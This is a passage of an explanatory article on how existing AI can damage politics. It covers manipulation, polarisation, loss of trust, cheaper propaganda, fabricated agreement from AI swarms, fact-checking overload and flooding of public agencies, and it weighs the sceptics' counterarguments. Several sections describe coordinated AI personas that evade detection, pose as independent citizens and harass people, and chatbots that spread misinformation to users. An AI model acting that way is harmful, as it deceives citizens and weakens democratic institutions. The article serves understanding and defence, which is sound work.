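# Political harm from AI that needs no capability breakthrough

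## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) already shapes much of what citizens read, hear and watch about politics. Some researchers argue that moderately capable AI can seriously damage politics without getting any better than it is. By this they mean systems already in wide use, or cheap to copy and run, such as ordinary chatbots, image and voice generators, and the algorithms that rank posts in a social media feed. The damage includes manipulation of citizens, hostility between political camps, and a loss of trust, even in sources that deserve it. Public debate about the dangers of AI tends to focus instead on the most advanced systems, present or future, and on what might happen if people lost control of them or used them to build weapons.

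In March 2023, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus gave an early, plain version of the general argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that would match people across the whole range of mental work. Marcus distinguished the risk from AGI from the risk from "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but has huge numbers of users and growing access to the outside world. He argued that harm depends less on intelligence than on power, which often depends on access. He was thinking of fraud and terrorism at least as much as elections. In July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* gave an official version of the political worry. The panel of 40 scientists and experts warned that AI makes persuasive content, including misleading content, easier to produce and target at scale, and that this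 can gradually weaken the "shared reality" on which democratic deliberation depends.

The claim has three parts, and it fails if any one of them does.

The claim requires only that current AI can produce persuasive political content at a roughly human level. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of political messages from language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. They concluded that the models' greatest potential effect, at that time, was to produce persuasive content of roughly human quality cheaply and quickly, rather than to improve much on what campaigns already write. According to the United Nations panel, extra training can make even small open-source models as persuasive as frontier ones, so this ability is not limited to the best-funded laboratories.

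The scale of the harm has to come from wide deployment, because one machine that writes as well as a competent pamphleteer is equivalent to only one more pamphleteer. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) names the properties that make greater scale possible. An AI system is "efficient" if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. The software also spreads fast, since outsiders often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Scale also comes from people who choose to use AI themselves. The United Nations panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week.

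The damage also has to be political. A thief who uses a voice generator to empty a pensioner's bank account does harm, but not political harm. Summerfield and colleagues sort the effects of AI on democracy into epistemic impacts on citizens' ability to make informed choices, material impacts on the mechanisms of elections and government, and foundational impacts on principles such as accountability and equality. The claim is mostly about epistemic impacts and the foundational impacts that result from them.

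AI can cause political harm without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of a society's ordinary workings. Forging a recording with a voice generator is misuse. But the paper lists the erosion of shared knowledge as a systemic risk, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. It also classes this erosion as an accumulative risk, which builds up from many small harms, rather than a decisive risk, which arrives in one sudden event.

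The claim is that this particular harm would still be possible if every laboratory had stopped at ordinary chatbots. It does not imply that AI progress has stalled. As of December 2026, frontier capabilities, the abilities that only the most advanced models have, are far beyond those of the first popular chatbots. In one test from earlier in the year, cited by the United Nations panel, the best models reproduced known flaws in real software 83.1% of the time, against 22.6% a year before. Better models could also make the harm worse and bring dangers of their own. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide risks should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The claim here is more modest because it requires no superhuman ability. It is about what AI can do, though, and showing that a harm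 is possible falls well short of showing that it has happened.

### Where the worry came from

The worry predates chatbots. Critics first blamed feed-ranking algorithms for degrading public debate and deepening partisanship. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues covered "political security" alongside digital and physical security in their survey of malicious uses of AI. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, but they had already identified most of the political harms discussed today, including bots posing as citizens, forged video and the easy denial of real evidence.

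A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only the smallest of its four versions because of concerns about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the larger versions in stages over nine months, after monitoring had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". The model OpenAI held back is very weak by the standards of 2026, which shows how quickly frontier technology becomes cheap.

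ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and many people came to see the 2024 elections as the major test of AI's political effects. After those elections, the essay *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) argued that attention should shift to slower risks, including the weakening of trustworthy sources of information.

### Manipulation, polarisation and loss of trust

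Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the research, contrasts it with "rational persuasion", honest argument that leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. Researchers disagree about where the line between the two falls, and the usual experiment does not settle it, because a chatbot that argues from accurate facts and one that invents its statistics may shift opinion by the same amount. The United Nations panel cites research in which raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from persuasion-optimised models to be probable misinformation, and false claims persuaded as well as true ones.

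Polarisation can mean a widening gap over policy (issue polarisation) or dislike and distrust of the other political side (affective polarisation). Affective polarisation can grow even when policy views don't change. False beliefs about opponents may increase it. Summerfield and colleagues cite a finding that US Republicans think 32% of Democrats are LGBTQ, when the figure is 6%, and that Democrats think 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year, when 2% do.

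Loss of trust is harder to define, because some distrust is healthy. Solaiman and colleagues explain that the slow release of GPT-2 was partly meant to get ordinary readers used to treating any text with slightly more suspicion. Distrust becomes harmful when people direct it at true information, or at institutions that are doing their job. One form of this harm is the liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once everyone knows that fakes are common. Trust can also fall without deception. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that careless everyday use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations could reduce public trust in them even if no chatbot ever swings an election.

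An invented case shows how these harms come apart. A town of 20,000 voters will decide on Sunday whether to sell its waterworks. On Wednesday a recording appears in which the mayor, who favours the sale, seems to promise the contract to a friend. The mayor never said it. An opponent made the clip at home with a cheap voice generator. (This much is realistic: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.)

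Some undecided residents believe the recording and vote against the sale. The forger has manipulated them and succeeded because the fake stayed convincing until Sunday.

Other residents made up their minds months ago, and the forgery doesn't change their votes. But the mayor's opponents now think of the mayor's supporters as crooks, and when the forgery comes to light, the supporters think of the opponents as forgers. Affective polarisation has therefore gone up on both sides.

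A month later, a genuine recording shows a councillor taking a bribe. The councillor claims it was made with AI, and enough people disregard the recording for the excuse to work. This harm is loss of trust, and it may well be strongest among residents who immediately recognised the first clip as fake. Exposing the forgery before the vote would have limited the manipulation, but it might also have made the councillor's excuse more believable. So a study showing that a fake changed no votes doesn't rule out the other two harms.

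### From content to weakened institutions

AI content harms a political system only after a series of steps, any of which can fail. Someone makes the content, it reaches people, it changes what they believe, and they behave differently as a result. Enough changed behaviour then weakens an institution, such as an election, a court or a free press.

AI's most obvious effect has been to make content very cheap to produce. Exposure, meaning that a message reaches someone at all, often costs more than generating the content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An influence operation, which is an organised attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it, can therefore have unlimited text and still have no audience. Some fear that operations could get around this with AI swarms, in which many AI-run personas coordinate to imitate independent people, or with chatbots, since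 the user starts the conversation.

Most experiments test changes in belief, which don't always lead to changes in behaviour. People can agree with a message and still stay at home on polling day. A false notice giving the wrong date can also make people miss the vote without changing their political beliefs. Damage to institutions takes the longest to appear and is the hardest to measure.

An example shows why the early steps matter so much. Suppose the waterworks recording reaches 2,000 people, 10% of the town's voters. It convinces 5% of them, or 100, and half of those switch from yes to no. Those 50 switched votes move the margin by 100, which would decide only a close contest. Doubling either the number of people reached or the share convinced would double the number of switched votes. Making the clip a hundred times cheaper would matter only if the forger used the savings to reach more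 people or make a more convincing fake.

This multiplication fits manipulation, but trust can be lost more directly. A liar's dividend requires only that people know fakes are circulating, whether or not any particular fake has convinced them. Brundage and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that even if bots did no more than lower trust online, they would help political groups that thrive in low-trust societies.

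### How experiments report effects

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot that argues for some policy, or to a control group, and then compare the two groups' average answers.

Researchers often report the effect of persuasion in percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment on policy issues, with 76,977 participants, in which AI had an effect of 12 points. If people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, an effect of that size means the average rating was 12 points higher than it otherwise would have been. It does not mean 12 people in every 100 changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees.

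Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. The United Nations panel cites a finding that extra training after a model's basic training can make it up to 51% more persuasive. That increase is relative to the original effect, so a model that moved people by 8 percentage points before would move them by about 12 after a 51% increase, not 59.

Studies that use different scales need a common unit, and the usual one is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The calculation is

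effect in standard deviations = (treatment average − control average) ÷ standard deviation.

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is a standardised effect of 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, this shift moves a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it. Among people who mostly agree, with a standard deviation of 10, the same shift would be an effect of 0.5, so a large standardised effect can reflect an unusually uniform sample.

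The last distinction is between people assigned to a treatment and people who receive it. Suppose a campaign picks 10,000 voters at random and sends them a link to a chatbot. Only 2,000 open it, and the chatbot moves those 2,000 by an average of 10 points. The average effect on everyone assigned, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect, is 2 points. Dividing by the share who opened the link (2 ÷ 0.2) recovers the 10, provided the link had no effect on people who didn't open it. Comparing openers with non-openers would be a mistake, because people who choose to talk politics with a chatbot already differ from those who don't.

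The 10 describes the strength of the conversation, while the 2 is much closer to what the campaign achieved. Laboratory studies mostly produce figures like the 10. Simon notes that researchers in a prominent study by the UK's AI Security Institute paid participants to talk to the models, and that nobody knows whether people would engage the same way outside such a setting.

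## The case that existing AI can already damage politics

People who think existing AI can already damage politics make four arguments: it removes the labour that used to limit propaganda, it can fake public agreement, it makes shared fact-checking too slow to be useful, and it can overwhelm public bodies with submissions. Each argument depends on a different factual premise, and some of these premises have better evidence than others.

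### Cheaper propaganda

A campaign that wanted a million different political posts once had to pay people to write them. CyberScoop reported in January 2023 that researchers, including OpenAI staff, had concluded that language models would probably make propaganda cheaper to produce for large influence operations. Sceptics replied that people would still have to check the output, and that disinformation had always been cheap to write. Later that year, Musser tried to work out what a propagandist pays per post in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023).

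Musser compared two ways of working. In a manual campaign, a writer earns an hourly wage w and produces L posts an hour, so each post costs w ÷ L. In a mixed campaign, a language model produces drafts and the worker only reviews them. The worker gets through drafts α times as fast as writing posts from scratch, each draft costs an amount IC in computing, and a proportion p of the drafts is good enough to post. The mixed campaign is cheaper whenever

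(w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L.

The part in the outer brackets is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft. Dividing it by p gives the cost of one usable post, since the campaign also pays for the drafts it throws away.

The midpoints of the ranges that Musser used are a wage of $5.47 an hour, a writing speed of 15 posts an hour, a reviewing speed six times as fast, and a computing cost of one cent per draft. At these values, a post written by hand costs 5.47 ÷ 15, or about 36 cents. Reviewing an AI draft costs 5.47 ÷ 90, or about 6 cents, plus the cent for computing. If three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs about 9 cents. That saves 27 cents a post, or $2.7 million over 10 million posts. If only one draft in five were usable, AI drafting would barely break even with writing by hand.

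Musser also ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. On average, the mixed campaign became cheaper once about 25% of drafts were usable. With 75% usable, it saved an average of $3 million over 10 million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some governments already worked at this scale. Musser estimated from data released by Twitter that accounts linked to Turkey had posted about 15 million tweets by the end of 2021.

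According to Musser, whether AI companies can take the saving away by monitoring for misuse and banning the accounts responsible depends on what else the propagandist could use. If the only alternative to a company's model is human writers, a 4% chance of detection per output is enough to make the model not worth using. But if a slightly worse model, with 70% of its drafts usable instead of 75%, is free to download, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the campaign. Beyond that point the propagandist would switch to the free model, which nobody can monitor because it runs on the propagandist's own computer. The cost argument is therefore mostly about AI that is easy to copy, and restricting the most advanced models would do little to answer it.

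The argument assumes that the labour of writing held propaganda back. Musser shows that the saving is large under stated assumptions, but doesn't show that campaigns have grown as a result. The assumptions are also rough, since the figures for wages and output come from a handful of reports, almost all about Russian operations, and the speed of reviewing comes from studies of programmers. More importantly, the formula covers only writing, and Musser notes that running a network of fake accounts often costs more than filling it with text. If writing made up 20% of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by 70% would reduce the total by only 14%.

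But the formula leaves out quality. Human propagandists often give themselves away by pasting the same text many times or mistranslating idioms, and language models make fewer such mistakes. Most of the remaining cost in a mixed campaign is the human reviewer's wage. Musser estimated that a post would cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents without a reviewer, but thought that most campaigns would still want a reviewer, given the models of 2023.

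### Fabricated agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) considers what could happen if software took over most of the human operators' work too. The paper appeared in *Science* in January 2026, and its 22 authors include Marcus and Summerfield. It defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties of its AI agents, which are programs that can plan and act with some independence. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adjust to the responses they get. They also need very little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

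Older networks of automated accounts, or botnets, repeated similar messages on a schedule so that a topic would look popular and the platform's algorithms would promote it. That made them fairly easy to catch, because detection systems look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. A swarm could give each persona its own voice and habits, which would make this detection less reliable. Its personas could also hold conversations and stay in a community long enough for other members to treat them as regulars.

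The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many separate people agree. People form opinions partly from what others around them think, which is often sensible. Suppose a resident of the town with the waterworks has no idea whether the sale would raise water bills, and five neighbours each say that it would. If each neighbour is right 60% of the time and reached that view independently, all five are about 7.6 times as likely to be right as wrong (0.6⁵ ÷ 0.4⁵), so the resident should be about 88% confident that bills would rise.

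If one operator runs all five accounts, their posts count as one opinion, which would justify 60% confidence at most. If the operator would make the same claim whether or not it was true, the posts provide no evidence. The resident has reasoned well but wrongly assumed that five people judged the matter separately. None of the posts has to be persuasive, or even contain a false statement about the waterworks, so the argument is hard to test with experiments on single messages or conversations.

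Schroeder and colleagues connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that many people's combined judgement can be better than that of experts. This works only if the judgements are reasonably independent, so that individual mistakes tend to cancel out. A swarm would weaken that independence, and real people would weaken it further by repeating what they took to be the common view.

The paper describes several other routes to harm. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician in a way that looks spontaneous, and the target might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out what was happening. Swarms could fill the web with text that later language models learn from. Exposing a swarm might not undo the damage, since some operators may be happy for people to learn that the voices they meet online could be fake.

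The article's remedies mostly target coordination and identity, so platforms would not have to judge what is true. It recommends that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits of the results. Users could opt in to labels on posts that probably come from a swarm. Better proof of identity would make fake accounts more expensive, but verified users could still post anonymously, because dissidents and whistleblowers may need to hide their names. An international "AI Influence Observatory" would collect and publish evidence of incidents. Platforms could also stop paying for content that swarms spread and discount fake engagement when they rank posts.

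The paper acknowledges that these measures are fallible, because real grassroots movements can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and attackers will learn to imitate those movements. The measures are meant to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover, and are not expected to stop them altogether. The paper also considers letting AI agents reply to detected manipulation with clearly labelled messages, but calls this perhaps the most perilous option, because a government could use the same tool against its critics.

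This argument assumes that swarms can operate among real users for long enough to pass as independent people. Most of the evidence in the *Science* article is about the components, such as persuasive text and agents that coordinate in experiments. The article describes the routes to harm as "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms and governments respond. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, reported still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

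That follow-up paper also clarifies what counts as a swarm by describing four levels of automation. At the first level, people use AI to write and translate their messages. At the second, people direct a set of AI-written personas. At the third, agents adapt their messages and targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, systems revise their own intermediate goals. The paper predicts that mixtures of people and AI will come well before full autonomy, because people can supply trusted accounts and local knowledge. Models perform worse in many African languages, which hampers both attackers and the software that might detect them.

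The two lower levels matter most for the claim about existing AI because they need only ordinary text generation and some human labour. Even a small set of personas can make one opinion look as if five people hold it.

### The loss of shared checks

Most citizens never verify political news themselves. They rely on journalists, courts and public records, and on people who disagree usually accepting some of the same evidence. Recordings have been especially useful because, if a minister denied making a remark, a tape could settle the matter even for the minister's supporters. Summerfield and colleagues call this authority an "epistemic backstop" for the news media and warn that realistic forgeries could remove it.

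Once anyone can forge a convincing recording, a recording alone no longer settles a dispute about what happened. People have to ask who made it, who has handled it since, and which expert says it is real. Those questions usually have answers, but accepting them means trusting a newspaper, a laboratory or a government office. People in opposing political camps may not trust the same ones, so they may still disagree about whether a recording is real after it has been checked.

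Some researchers discuss this under the name "epistemic security". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge uses the term for a society's capacity to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce reliable information. The definition focuses on protecting processes, such as reporting and scientific research, more than any particular belief. A society could therefore be epistemically insecure while most of what its members believe is still true, because it would struggle the next time it had to find something out quickly.

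The second part of the argument is about speed. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an "epistemic flood", in which making plausible content becomes much easier than verifying it. To correct a false claim, someone has to find its many variants, trace where they came from, write a rebuttal and get it to the same audience in time. A team of fact-checkers that can examine 20 clips a day could check them all if 15 arrived, but at most 10% if 200 did. Doubling the staff would only raise that to 20%. Some of the unchecked clips would be genuine, and the public wouldn't know which.

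A flood of fakes can damage politics even if every fake is poor. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, which cost almost nothing to make but led to a multistate investigation. Repetition may add to the damage. Summerfield and colleagues note that people are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, however implausible it is.

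The weakest point of this argument is its assumption that checking cannot speed up as much as forgery has, since AI can check claims too. Summerfield and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT agreed with human fact-checkers on about 70% of more than 20,000 news items. It did equally well on events from after its training, which suggests that it was judging how plausible the items sounded instead of looking anything up. The 70% figure comes from an early model and is out of date. But they also cite an experiment in which people were just as likely to believe and share items that ChatGPT had marked false as items it had marked true, a problem that better accuracy doesn't fix. Hidden digital marks that identify AI content don't help much either, because people can often remove them easily.

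Making a fake takes less effort than checking one, as documented cases illustrate, but it is still only a forecast that people will lose shared ways of checking what is true. Summerfield and colleagues list seven places where political deepfakes appeared in 2024, but found little evidence that any of them materially changed an election. The forecast also depends on the size of the liar's dividend, which is the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake.

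Experts who accept the danger disagree about who should deal with it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, treats the "loss of consensus reality" as a risk in its own right. One respondent argued that other experts misjudge how far the makers of general-purpose AI can prevent it, and wanted the organisations and people who use AI to take more of the responsibility.

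### Overloaded institutions

In their position paper, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI could also do political harm through text that is honest, polite and accurate. They define sociopolitical risks as threats to a society's capacity to work out its own interests and pursue them through accountable institutions. For example, a million coherent submissions that break no rule can overwhelm the agency that has to read them. Unlike a toxic chatbot reply, which is a fault in the model that its maker can try to fix, this harm would not show up in tests that examine a model's answers one at a time.

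The argument is that public administration relies on participation taking effort. Writing an objection or an appeal takes time, so most people don't bother, and officials can usually read what arrives. AI removes most of the effort for the sender, while the law often still obliges the agency to respond. If an agency has ten staff who each read 30 comments a day, a million comments would take them more than 13 years. Each group also has a reason to send more once its rivals do, since it otherwise risks being overlooked.

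The agency can use AI to sort the comments, but the sorting then determines whose comments are heard, so its errors have political consequences. A filter strict enough to stop the flood also rejects comments from real citizens. The authors expect many agencies to respond with fees or more complicated forms, which well-resourced groups can handle most easily.

Verifying commenters' identities would not solve the whole problem. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, an expanded draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a consultation in which every comment comes from a verified person. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knew or cared a lot about the issue. If everyone has AI help, such letters are no longer a sign of either, and the agency may misread public opinion even though nobody has cheated. Guzman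 Piedrahita and colleagues suggest replacing some open comment processes with votes on short statements or with randomly selected citizens' panels.

Activists can overload election offices without AI. After the 2020 US election, they sent so many records requests to local offices that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. AI would make such campaigns easier to run. Summerfield and colleagues describe EagleAI, a tool that lets partisan groups challenge the registrations of large numbers of voters on thin evidence. Activists could file the challenges just before a deadline, leaving officials no time to examine them.

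The best-known recent case of mass comments comes from Southern California, though it is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In June 2025, the board of the region's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have discouraged new gas heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 comments against them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Agency insiders said the comments almost certainly influenced the vote, since an agenda item normally attracts only a handful. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story, which Government Technology also ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

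CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in the campaign. Takemura also reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. That is a bad sign, but five replies are too few to judge 20,000 comments. The board had other reasons to hesitate, because almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. State lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). So far, the case is better evidence that mass comments can sway an agency than that AI wrote them.

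Broader evidence comes from a survey of government services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI. The survey began with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases from 11 countries. Government officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of these cases. Some German social courts, for example, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation.

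In 87% of the cases, the AI did nothing more advanced than write text, and people handled the rest of the process themselves. This is good evidence that existing AI is enough to damage politics. But most of the people involved were acting in good faith. Someone who uses a chatbot to appeal against a refused benefit may well be entitled to the money, and is not attacking the court. Only a few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass records requests or challenges to voter registrations.

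Schmitz and colleagues looked only for cases that someone had already linked to AI, so they can't say how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to them. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. They describe the strain so far as moderate and think outright collapse is unlikely, so an agency paralysed by a million AI-written submissions remains a forecast.

They are more worried about how governments will protect themselves. In 14 of the 84 cases, officials had already made submissions harder, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Such measures are quick and usually work, but they most deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers. An agency could keep running well this way while fewer of the people it serves can reach it.

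## The case that these fears are exaggerated

Several researchers who study news, politics and the psychology of belief doubt that the savings Musser calculated will help propagandists much. They argue that falsehoods were already cheap and plentiful, and that most people paid them little attention.

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) challenged the fears that AI would produce more misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive), make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader. Simon and Altay extended the argument to elections in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, a July 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

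### Demand for falsehoods

According to Simon, Altay and Mercier, people will read extra misinformation only if there was too little before, or if they wanted falsehoods they couldn't find. Neither seems likely. Anyone who wants to read that an election was stolen can already find more articles than they have time for, usually free, while good journalism often costs money. Yet the average internet user reads very little of this material. A small, very active minority reads most of it, and these people stand out for their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in countries with more corruption.

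People's limited attention also limits the effect of false posts. A resident of the waterworks town who reads ten posts a day will still read ten if the number of false posts about the sale rises from 50 to 5,000. Most people return to a few familiar sources, so the extra posts are less likely to crowd out true ones than if people picked posts at random.

This argument is strong for the average reader, but an average can hide large differences between readers. If 1% of what the town's 20,000 residents read is false, the false items might be spread evenly among them, or 200 residents might be reading nothing else. In the research, the pattern is closer to the second case, and 200 people who are sure the mayor is corrupt are enough to besiege the town hall. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex who shares the sceptics' view, acknowledged in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on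 How Persuasion Works* that fake news played a role in the racist riots in the UK in 2024.

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that misinformation, under a reasonably broad definition, is common enough to matter and changes important beliefs and behaviour. Williams objects that a definition broad enough to cover all misleading communication merely renames human error, so the disagreement is partly about what to count. Even if Ecker and colleagues are right about misinformation in general, it doesn't follow that AI will enlarge the minority who are receptive to it, which is what the sceptics doubt.

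A different reply is that supply can create demand, because feed-ranking algorithms choose much of what people see. Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, by a specialist who worked on election safety at large technology companies, argues that feeds ranked by engagement spread divisive and misleading posts further, whoever made them. Someone who never went looking for stories about the mayor might linger on one and then be shown ten more.

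The specialist agrees with the sceptics that making content is not the key problem, and blames distribution. But the ranking algorithm is a moderately capable AI system. If feeds do create an appetite for falsehoods, the sceptics could be right about text generators while existing AI still caused harm through ranking. It is uncertain how much of that appetite feeds create. The Integrity Institute article relies on professional experience rather than measurement, and Simon and Altay cite research in which the people most susceptible to misinformation actively searched for it.

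### Better fakes

Forgers have had Photoshop for decades but often don't use it. Fact-checkers struggle more with "cheapfakes", such as a cropped image or a real photograph with a false caption, than with deepfakes. Cheapfakes work because their audience cares more about the story than about how well the fake is made. A shaky clip may even look more authentic than a perfect one. Simon and Altay add that people judge a recording largely by who shares it. AI can't give a stranger the BBC's reputation, so a poor phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger.

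Simon, Altay and Mercier also argued that, because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before people read more misinformation than reliable news.

A simple calculation shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose 95 of every 100 news items people read are reliable and five are misleading. If AI makes reliable items 2% more appealing, people read about 1.9 more of them. For people to read 1.9 more misleading items, those items would have to become 38% more appealing, which is 19 times the improvement. If only one item in 100 is misleading, the improvement would have to be 99 times as large.

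The calculation assumes that one extra true item cancels one extra false one. That is fair for judging whether the average person's reading gets worse, but a true report about the weather doesn't correct a false notice about the date of the vote. The argument also assumed that AI would help reliable publishers about as much as it helped liars. By 2025, Simon and Altay had largely dropped that assumption. They expected producers of misinformation to gain more from cheap, high-quality content, because news organisations have reputations to protect and use AI cautiously. They still thought the gain would matter little in elections.

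A fake's quality probably matters most when there is no time to check it. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* points to last-minute fakes that keep people from voting or show a candidate in an invented event. A fact-checker can often expose a miscaptioned photograph by finding the original, but an invented scene has no original. Even a forger with a small audience could benefit from the resulting delay in exposing the fake.

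### Personalised messages

The fear of personalised propaganda owes much to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that many people credited with swaying the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election in 2016. It claimed to use personal data to aim political messages at the right people, a practice called microtargeting. Later research largely debunked the claims about its power.

AI removes one obstacle to targeting voters individually, the cost of writing a separate message for each. Simon and Altay describe several that remain. Campaigns still have to pay platforms to deliver the messages, and many voters ignore political advertising or dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information. Experiments also suggest that targeting brings little extra benefit once it uses more than a few personal attributes. In one test, GPT-4's tailored messages were persuasive, but no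 more so than its untailored ones.

Campaigns don't always use the tools they have. They spend most of their targeted advertising money on ads that they target by a single criterion, such as gender. After the 2024 US election, Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, reported that most campaign teams had used AI for modest tasks like drafting emails.

Chatbots avoid the delivery problem because the user starts the conversation. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier raised the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but only in a footnote, where they called the idea "entirely speculative".

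Two years later, Simon and Altay answered it in full. They noted that no AI company had said it would let political parties deliver tailored messages through its chatbot. They also compared a chatbot's mistakes with those of friends and relatives, who often get things wrong without changing anyone's politics. They added that even romantic partners seem to change each other's political views very little.

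The comparisons between chatbots and friends or partners are weaker than they look. Friends make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out, whereas a popular chatbot can give millions of people the same wrong answer. Couples tend to share political views before they meet, so they have little to change each other's minds about. People who choose a chatbot for help with spreadsheets haven't chosen it for its political leanings, so it may have more room to change their views.

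The sceptics rely heavily on "epistemic vigilance", the habit of checking what others say against what one already believes and how far one trusts the speaker, but people may not stay this vigilant with chatbots. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) offers the hypothesis that the qualities that make chatbots useful may also let them bypass these checks. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a related danger, in which people let a chatbot form and maintain their beliefs. People who do this aren't gullible in the ordinary sense, and may have good reason to trust the chatbot on most subjects.

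### Persuasion in elections

Campaigns, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Simon and Altay collect evidence that this spending changes few minds. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on advertising and personal contact, and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in US general elections was zero. The average effect in their own nine new experiments was also zero. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had a small effect on turnout.

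People weigh their own beliefs more heavily than what others tell them, which makes them hard to mislead but also hard to inform. An analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that they were good at spotting false news but too suspicious of true news. Simon and Altay also respond to Summerfield and colleagues' concern that repetition makes false statements believable. They note that when people repeatedly saw false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans became more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

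The 2024 elections seemed to support the sceptics, since Meta reported that AI produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, the results would have differed visibly from the polls. They accept that subtler effects could have gone unnoticed.

A subtle effect might decide a close election. Suppose five million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000 votes. If just over 5,000 of the winner's supporters, about 0.1% of all voters, had switched sides, the runner-up would have won. Experiments can't easily rule out an effect that small, because a simple comparison between two groups would need nearly four million voters in each to detect a 0.1-point change in vote share reliably. So "zero on average" in the existing studies means that any effect was too small to detect, but it could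 still be large enough to decide a close race.

AI could one day decide a close election, but that doesn't make it a greater threat than the many other things that could. When the margin is 5,000 votes, rain or a clumsy interview might change the result. Both sides can also use AI, and their efforts may partly cancel out.

### Williams's four points

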